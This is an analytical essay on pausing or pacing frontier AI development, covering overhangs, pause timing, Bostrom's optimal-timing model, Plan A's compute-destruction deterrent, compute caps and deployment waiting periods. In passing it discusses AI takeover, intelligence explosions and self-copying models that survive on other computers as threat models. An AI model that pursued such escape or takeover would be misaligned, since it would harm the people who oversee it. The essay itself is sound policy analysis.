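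One assumption is that dangerous capabilities begin at 10 points, rather than at 9, 7 or 2. If they begin at a lower level, the pause looks better, because catch-up progress after the pause has erased less of the delay by then. But not knowing where the danger begins is also a reason to take small steps, which leave more chance of a warning.

Defenders of the smooth path also assume that developers would fully catch up after a pause. The essay, like Heninger's work, argues that a pause would probably weaken several inputs at once. It adds that some of these inputs depend on one another, so developers could not make up all the lost work at the same time. The essay's other evidence, a chip shortage in 2023, is weaker. The shortage showed that chips were a bottleneck, but a pause limited to the largest training runs would give manufacturers time to relieve that bottleneck.

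The remaining assumption is that researchers learn much more from stronger models, and that what they learn still applies once models become dangerous. People disagree most about this assumption, but the essay points out that those who accept it usually expect the last stretch before superintelligence to take only a couple of years even without a pause. A burst would therefore take away much research time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most, which the essay considers unlikely. Since 2023, AI has begun to speed up AI research. That makes a quick burst easier to imagine, but it also shortens the last stretch without a pause, so a burst has less research time to take away.

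The essay makes a good case that catch-up will be partial and that the delay has some value. But it measures the harm of a burst mainly in lost time for alignment research. Unpatched software, overloaded testing teams and late warnings are separate harms, and they are the main reasons to think z is above 1.

### Pausing early or late

The timing of the pause matters because catch-up uses up the delay. Suppose again that only the steps above level 9 are dangerous. On path C, developers have made up half of the nine months by the time they reach level 9, and they take the dangerous steps an average of 3.75 months later than on path A. If they instead halt at level 9 and then advance at the same 2 units a month, the average delay is 8.25 months. The late pause lowers the hazard of those steps as long as z is below about 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the early pause. Researchers also have stronger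 models to study during a late pause. An early pause was mostly better in Gan's model, but the laboratory in that model resumed at its old pace, so it kept the whole delay.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case for pausing late. His analysis is "person-affecting", which means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as

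(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. On these assumptions, even a 97 percent risk is about worth taking if the only alternative is never to build it.

Waiting could still be better than launching immediately. Let p₀ be the risk from an immediate launch, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best wait in years is

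t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these waits:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 years | 0 years | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly. If safety work reduces the risk very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it achieves very little, people die during the delay with almost no reduction in risk.

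A later version of the model lets the pace of safety research change. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", because they can test the real system and use it to help with the research. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is usually to pause for between a few months and a few years after AGI becomes available but before deploying it widely. In some cases it is also best to develop AGI faster than would happen by default, so that the windfall comes earlier.

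This is a good argument for having time available late, but it has little bearing on the danger of hurrying earlier. In these models, the risk at launch depends on how much safety work researchers have done, so reaching AGI in a burst is no more dangerous than reaching it steadily if the safety work is the same. Another assumption in the models is that developers can stop once they have AGI.

### Replies to Bostrom

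How long a delay is justified depends largely on whether only existing people count. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls ignoring future people in this context "a morally glaring omission". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, applies the same reasoning to civilization as a whole, which also faces a background risk while it waits, from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. Carlsmith puts this risk at roughly 0.1 percent a year, far below the yearly death rate of individuals, so a civilization that cares about its future can justify waiting much longer.

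Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 percent is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Bostrom's rate would fit an average of 40 remaining years of life if death rates were constant, but they rise with age, and most people alive today will die decades from now. The lower rate is therefore better for judging a wait of a few years. If the initial risk is 20 percent and halves every year, using the lower rate in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from 2.6 years to 4.4.

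On Carlsmith's figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. Carlsmith thinks delay could easily achieve this for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. The same reasoning counts against pausing even for a 1 percent risk, or until there is something like a proof of safety, because once the remaining risk is small, another year may not reduce it by enough.

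Other critics object that life-years leave out much of what living people want, including a future for their children and for humanity. Bostrom replies in the paper that some old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but some young people would want to hurry for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two roughly cancel. That does not answer people who simply want humanity to continue. Critics also note that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would make a longer wait worthwhile, but treats it as a variation on the main analysis.

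Bostrom does not claim that the models support any particular policy. He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, one of which is an overhang that ends in explosive progress. Development could also move underground or to less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could push it into the military. Countries could cheat on an agreement or fight over accusations of cheating. Poor regulation could add paperwork without reducing risk, while strict enforcement could require a dangerous amount of state power. A pause could cause a recession that makes politics more hostile, prolong the world's exposure to the AI it already has, or become a permanent ban.

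The other dangers on the list are political. Campaigners could draw attention to AI's strategic value and intensify the race, become extreme and polarize the debate, or provoke companies into shutting out safety researchers. If governments ignored the warnings and nothing terrible happened, the people who gave the warnings would lose credibility. If governments paused too early, people might think the pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again.

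Most of these objections apply to any enforced slowdown, including path E, but a different way of slowing down could largely avoid the overhang objection.

### Whether a late pause would happen

A late pause may be worth more but harder to get. AI that can do most human work would be extremely valuable, so companies would have more money to lose by stopping and more to spend on lobbying. AI that could speed up safety research could also speed up capability research, where success is easier to measure. A small group might then be able to secretly continue work that once took a whole laboratory. A leading company would also have to weigh a certain loss of profit against a possible catastrophe, under heavy pressure to believe that the danger was small.

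Governments could lose the ability to stop AI development as well as the will to do so. *The Closing Window* (2026), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how this might happen. Chips could spread too widely to monitor, better algorithms could reduce the number of chips that dangerous AI requires, or a developer could release a catastrophically dangerous model. Some of these changes would continue during an early pause unless it also covered chips and algorithms.

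In the example, the late pause gives 8.25 months of delay where it matters, and the early pause gives 3.75. If developers can pause only once, waiting for the late pause gives more delay on average as long as it is at least 45 percent as likely to happen as the early one. This calculation values a month with strong models the same as a month with weak ones. If a month with strong models is worth twice as much, the late pause needs to be only about 23 percent as likely.

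Support for pausing could also grow. Job losses might turn more voters against AI, and incidents can change minds inside the industry. OpenAI's first safety pause followed the Hugging Face breach and its tests of Astra, and weaker models could not have given OpenAI either reason to pause. This suggests that a late pause is possible, though OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for only two weeks, while the pauses in Bostrom's models last months or years.

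A conditional pause is meant to settle the timing in advance. Developers continue until a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, such as copying itself and surviving on other computers without help. They then stop until they can show that the danger is under control. Supporters argue that this gives researchers more time with powerful models and is easier to agree on, because nobody has to give up what they are already doing. The pause also seems likely to last longer, since clear evidence of danger would strengthen the will to maintain it.

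Supporters of conditional pauses take seriously the risk of an overhang, in which progress speeds up after the pause, and the risk that less careful developers catch up during it. They still think both risks are better than continuing with a model that looks as though it could be very dangerous. An overhang is also less of a worry if the pause comes late and lasts only until developers have solved a specific problem.

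A conditional pause can come too late if its test gives no early warning. OpenAI's models went from never beating the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range to always beating it, so a threshold based on that range would have triggered a pause only after the dangerous model existed. Developers can leave a margin by pausing when a model passes an easier test, but the easier the test, the more a conditional pause resembles an early one.

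### How much delay people think is needed

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States' lead over China is too short for the many years of slowdown they think necessary, so they see the pause as a way to buy time and show China that the United States is serious while the two countries negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China.

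If many years of delay are possible, a somewhat faster finish would matter less, provided researchers kept learning. A jump is a greater risk under the fallback, because both countries would leave the pause with more chips than they had at the start and a stronger reason to use them quickly, which would make it hard to go slowly.

Amodei expects much more from a delay of only a year or two. In his November essay, he calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" and argues for slowing down without stopping. He says Anthropic would stop, however, if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His proposals include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones.

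Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The waiting period alone would therefore provide less than half of even the one-year delay Amodei hopes for. A regulator could lengthen the waiting period, and his other proposals, such as letting governments block dangerous training runs, might add more delay.

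The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks AI development has to stop and that slowing it down is not enough. He compares it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, which he considered too fast because the driver has no idea where the edge is. When Anthropic announced that its own first waiting period would last 14 days, he revised his estimate of the proposed speed to 85 km/h.

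Slower progress does help if people can detect dangers early enough to respond, so the comparison depends on how often dangers first appear in a mild form. If they usually stay hidden, slower progress only postpones the harm, and the extra time is useful mainly for research that makes the dangers easier to detect. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* takes a middle position, arguing that a slowdown should be concentrated in the critical window of capability, where efforts to reduce risk do the most good. It favors adjustable taxes for some risks, including a tax on the use of powerful models to control how quickly they displace workers.

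Carlsmith expects that a wiser and better coordinated world would spend several years on safety before building superintelligence. In the actual world, Carlsmith supports building the means to restrain AI but worries that this could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage. Better algorithms also limit how long a pause can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress by cutting research, although AI researchers might speed it up again.

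Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but that a pause of decades would be much harder. Safety researchers could solve the easiest remaining problems in the first few years, so those years would be the most valuable part of even a very long pause.

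## How a pause ends: planned resumption and sudden collapse

A nine-month halt can lead to path B, C or D, and the chips and methods that developers have stored up only partly determine which. If a regulator lets the frontier rise by just one level per month after the halt, developers follow path D even if they could go four times as fast. In the earlier example that included safety research, the cumulative step hazard was about five times as high on path B as on path D with a speed exponent of 2, but only about 30 percent higher with an exponent of 1.

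### Staged release and fixed dates

In a staged release, a regulator raises a ceiling on capability in steps, and developers move up only after passing the tests for each step. Biologists resumed recombinant DNA research in roughly this way. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a similar approach for AI. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, companies keep training models in monitored data centres, and both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of top human geniuses and use AIs at that level to work on alignment.

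A drawback of staged release is that the overhang can last as long as the release does. Developers who could advance 4 units a month but are allowed only 1 still have unused chips and methods, and may be adding to them. The limit therefore has to stay in force the whole time.

When a pause ends on a fixed date, developers use up the overhang in a burst, because they can have data centres and training plans ready for the first day. Any company that holds back to run more tests falls behind. A fixed date also reassures investors and staff, and gives governments a deadline to prepare for. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by the campaign group PauseAI, still rejects one. PauseAI wants a pause to last until there is broad agreement that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. It admits that less careful companies might use a pause of a set length to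 catch up. But if nobody can say what would satisfy PauseAI's condition, a pause without a date may end only when governments lose patience with it.

Economists have studied the related problem of how quickly to adopt a technology whose dangers are unknown. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), a new technology is more productive than the old one but might turn out to cause a disaster, and industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage.

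Slow adoption followed by fast adoption looks a little like path B, but in Acemoglu and Lensman's model the later speed depends on what people have learned about the technology they are adopting. People would learn little about the dangers of level 9 during a halt at level 0. Each new level of AI may also bring new dangers, so a good record at lower levels justifies less confidence than it would for a technology that stays the same.

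Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn about a technology's harms. The rule with the best guaranteed result leaves research untaxed up to a hard limit. If the regulator raises that limit as evidence comes in, the technology is released in stages.

### When an agreement collapses

A planned ending requires the agreement to last until the plan is complete, and arms control agreements often don't last as long as planned. Astral Codex Ten gives the examples of New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, reports the AI Futures Project's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance of the agreement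 collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6 percent a year, or 18 percent over the first three years.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how fast an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could be if the pause collapsed. Plan A holds back software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The effect is smaller in Gan's model, where research speed rises only with the square root of computing power. The table applies both assumptions to an explosion that would have taken a year with the computing power of 2030.

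| Year of collapse | Computing power compared with 2030 | Duration, five times as fast per tenfold increase | Duration, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days |

These speeds are probably too high, since some experiments and training runs take time no matter how many chips are available. But even at the slower estimated speeds, people would have almost no time to respond. Unused algorithms would make progress even faster. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could immediately start using all the forbidden ones.

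Forethought points out that how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the plan. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to cause extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. If a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the stored chips could make things much worse.

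### Several rivals at once

A company that pauses alone and later catches up moves through capability levels its rivals have already reached. Other people have tested models that capable, and some of their fixes may work on the company's own models. After an agreement to pause collapses, several developers may reach levels that no one has tested at around the same time.

In the earlier example of step hazard without safety research, one developer on path B had an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with a speed exponent of 1, and a 38 percent chance with an exponent of 2. If three developers each take the same steps and each adds the same hazard, the chances are 30 and 76 percent. Three developers on path A would also face a 30 percent risk, so having several rivals is not in itself a reason to prefer steady progress, unless the pause created them. A pause can do this because companies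 and countries that are behind can reach the ceiling and collect chips while the leaders stand still. If a pause turns one leader into three equals, the risk rises from 11 to 30 percent even when speed does no harm.

Faster progress also means that a cautious developer falls further behind its rivals. At 4 units a month, a developer who stops for two weeks to test a model lets the others get 2 units ahead, compared with half a unit at the old pace. The developer might accept the smaller loss but not the larger one. No developer could count on the others to stop too, since the inspectors and shared tests might have disappeared with the agreement.

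*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources, as a stock of unused chips would, always brings AGI sooner. Whether this makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of companies is above the critical number.

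Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power as China, which gives American companies some room to be careful. Under Plan A, that advantage would shrink to less than two to one by 2040, and China would have access to the same published algorithms. Forethought worries that this would make China much more likely to win a race if the pause collapsed.

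Fear that a pause will collapse can help cause the collapse. If a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, each country has a reason to break the agreement before the other does. A country that plans the breach also gains an advantage by preparing in advance, as the Soviet Union did before it ended the nuclear test moratorium.

Putting all frontier development into one international project would avoid competition while the project lasted. PauseAI does not propose such a project, because it would create a single point of failure, but would let countries discuss the idea once a pause was in place. If the partners fell out, each might leave with a copy of the same models and methods, and none would be far enough ahead to risk a delay. The project's security and testing teams would also have to split up or choose a side. If an agreement between separate companies collapsed,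 each company would at least keep its own safety staff.

### Plan A's answer to unused computing power

The AI Futures Project knew that Plan A would leave a large overhang, and proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with it. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips in each country's data centres would stop working without regular encrypted permission from the other. If either side broke the agreement, the other would withhold permission and destroy the data centres. This would remove much of the overhang before anyone could use it.

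Forethought sees three weaknesses. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, and by then the explosion could be over, or the violator could have copied its models somewhere safe. Destroying the data centres could also take too long, especially if the violator had sent troops to defend them or had disabled the shutdown mechanism. But Forethought is most concerned that the other country might decide not to act. China would know that if it destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own, and the United States would keep its lead in models and algorithms. To prevent a quick recovery, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy.

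Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because each side is afraid to use its weapons. If each side were equally afraid to destroy the other's data centres, a side that violated the pause would win. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval, but this would give AI control over a military attack while people were still unsure whether they could trust it.

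The AI Futures Project considers destroying compute less important for pacing only within the United States, because such pacing could probably provide only about a year before China caught up and would leave much less computing power unused.

### Freezing chips and research

Another way to prevent a jump is to stop the overhang from building up. Gan assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so after a nine-month halt it would have 2.8 times as much. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of how research speed depends on computing power, research would then be about twice as fast, roughly as on path C. Stopping chip production during the pause would remove this source of extra speed, however the pause ended.

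PauseAI therefore supports a pause on improvements in computing hardware and relevant algorithms, as well as on large models. It notes that a ban on algorithms would be harder to enforce, because chips are easier to trace than software. Inspectors can count factories and large data centres, but a few researchers can test an idea on a small computer and keep the result secret.

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It contains a draft treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can develop it safely. The treaty would limit the size of training runs, track chips, and prohibit research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. The paper also includes a plan for moving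 countries in stages from weaker measures to the full agreement. The proposal's great weakness is political, since it would require governments to give up more than other proposals do, and for longer. If some researchers kept improving their algorithms in secret, the treaty would also have to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips.

Forethought leans toward freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly, the reverse of Plan A. Developers would then have much less accumulated computing power to use if the pause collapsed. One safety drawback is that software progress may depend on models whose reasoning people can't read, whereas more computing power lets developers build very large models that reason in readable text. New software could also leak to secret projects. Forethought's main argument is that a hardware freeze is easier to reverse. Countries can build more chips if the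 freeze turns out to be a mistake, but reversing Plan A would mean destroying expensive data centres and factories. That is a good reason to begin with the freeze when nobody knows which plan is safer.

### Rules for companies that keep working

Most current proposals would slow development without stopping it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that almost all of them create some kind of overhang. The table includes the two freezes for comparison.

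| Rule | What it limits | What inspectors must check | What can still build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on chip production | Total computing power | Factories and data centres | Training methods |
| Ban on capability research | New training methods | Code, staff and small experiments | Chips |
| Cap on computing power for capability research | Share of a company's chips | Every significant use of the chips | Chips doing other work |
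| Waiting period | Use of new models in research | What each model does inside the company | Stronger models not yet in use |
| Limit on pretraining perplexity | Strength of newly pretrained models | Test results, data and training methods | Chips and pretraining methods |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | Danger a company may create | Models, safeguards and plans | Capability that is still too risky to use |

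Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on computing power under which companies would log and classify every job on their chips, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them. In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its computing power in capability research and moves most of that to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to negotiate something more lasting.

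Companies could get around a cap by labelling capability research as safety research, or by having customers generate training data and send it back. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. The AI Futures Project proposes discouraging mislabelled work by making companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that did capability research under that label would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

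The way a cap ends matters as much as its size. If a company raised the share of its computing power used for capability research from 15 back to 64 percent overnight, that research would have more than four times the computing power and would go roughly two to three times as fast under the two rules used above. A regulator could avoid most of the shock by raising the cap a few percentage points at a time.

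A perplexity limit applies to the models themselves. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but point out that companies could manipulate the measurement. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

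Perplexity limits also don't cover later stages of training. Larsen and colleagues think developers could plausibly build a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models with further training alone. Meanwhile, unused pretraining methods would accumulate, and other developers could steal them. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research into pretraining. They think developers may never rush through the overhang if regulators lift the limits gradually.

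A ceiling on risk is the most flexible of these rules. The AI Futures Project suggests an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month, assuming three frontier companies, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk in advance. For comparison, US aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A risk ceiling permits some catch-up if safety research has made catching up safer. In the earlier example, the hazard at a speed of 1 unit a month falls from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent during a nine-month halt. Developers could then advance at about 1.7 units a month with a speed exponent of 1, or 1.3 with an exponent of 2, without exceeding a 1 percent ceiling.

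That calculation is possible only because the example states the hazard. Real assessors would have to estimate it for models that did not exist yet, while companies pressed them to keep the figure low. A hostile government could also use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. In August, the AI Futures Project described a well-run version as its best guess at the ideal system. By December, Lifland was recommending caps on computing power for now.

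### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei's proposed waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how such a rule could operate. Before using a version of a model for anything except safety tests, a developer would file a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor and wait a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, such as when a developer needs a repaired model to stop a harmful one. The developer could continue training during the wait. If the rule also blocked training, developers would accumulate methods they had not yet used, and would be encouraged to submit fewer versions for testing.

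*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when the developer releases the model to the public. He reasons that a developer who doesn't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it to build its successor. This would also give outsiders time to find problems first, although a company might be tempted to release a dangerous model early to start the clock.

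Auditors would need to know what was running on all of a company's chips, because a developer could otherwise use the new model secretly. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all limits on AI research depend on this kind of check, even limits that don't mention computing power.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table shows their results alongside the project's own estimates for earlier milestones.

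| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates are reasonably consistent. The delay generally grows from one milestone to the next because developers have to wait again for each new generation of AI models. But this consistency is only weak evidence that the figures are right, since both sets come from versions of the same model.

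During each wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Häggström's simpler calculation leaves out this continuing research. Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI. At 14 days each, that makes 84 days of delay, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure. Häggström calls even this estimate optimistic.

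A different assumption about AI research would change the forecast by more than any of these waiting periods. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model in which AI is slow to learn which research results will prove useful in practice. This variant predicts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything in February 2029. If AI learns this skill as quickly as the original model assumes, the predicted date is June 2027. The modelled delays are therefore better for comparing rules than for predicting dates. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that caps slow research immediately while waiting periods help more in the long term, and suggests that ideally both would be used.

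Anthropic has adopted only the shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The company describes this as an experiment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In the AI Futures Project's model, this step delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Amodei explained that the delay, from November to January, was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The 60-to-90-day wait remains a proposal for legislation that would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

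A waiting period also does less damage than a halt if it fails. Under a 60-day rule, the models waiting for use are at most 60 days old, so a developer who broke the rule would gain at most 60 days of model progress, however long the rule had been in force. That could still be a large gain if AI were improving very quickly. Under a halt, the gain from breaking the rule grows each month as chips and methods accumulate.
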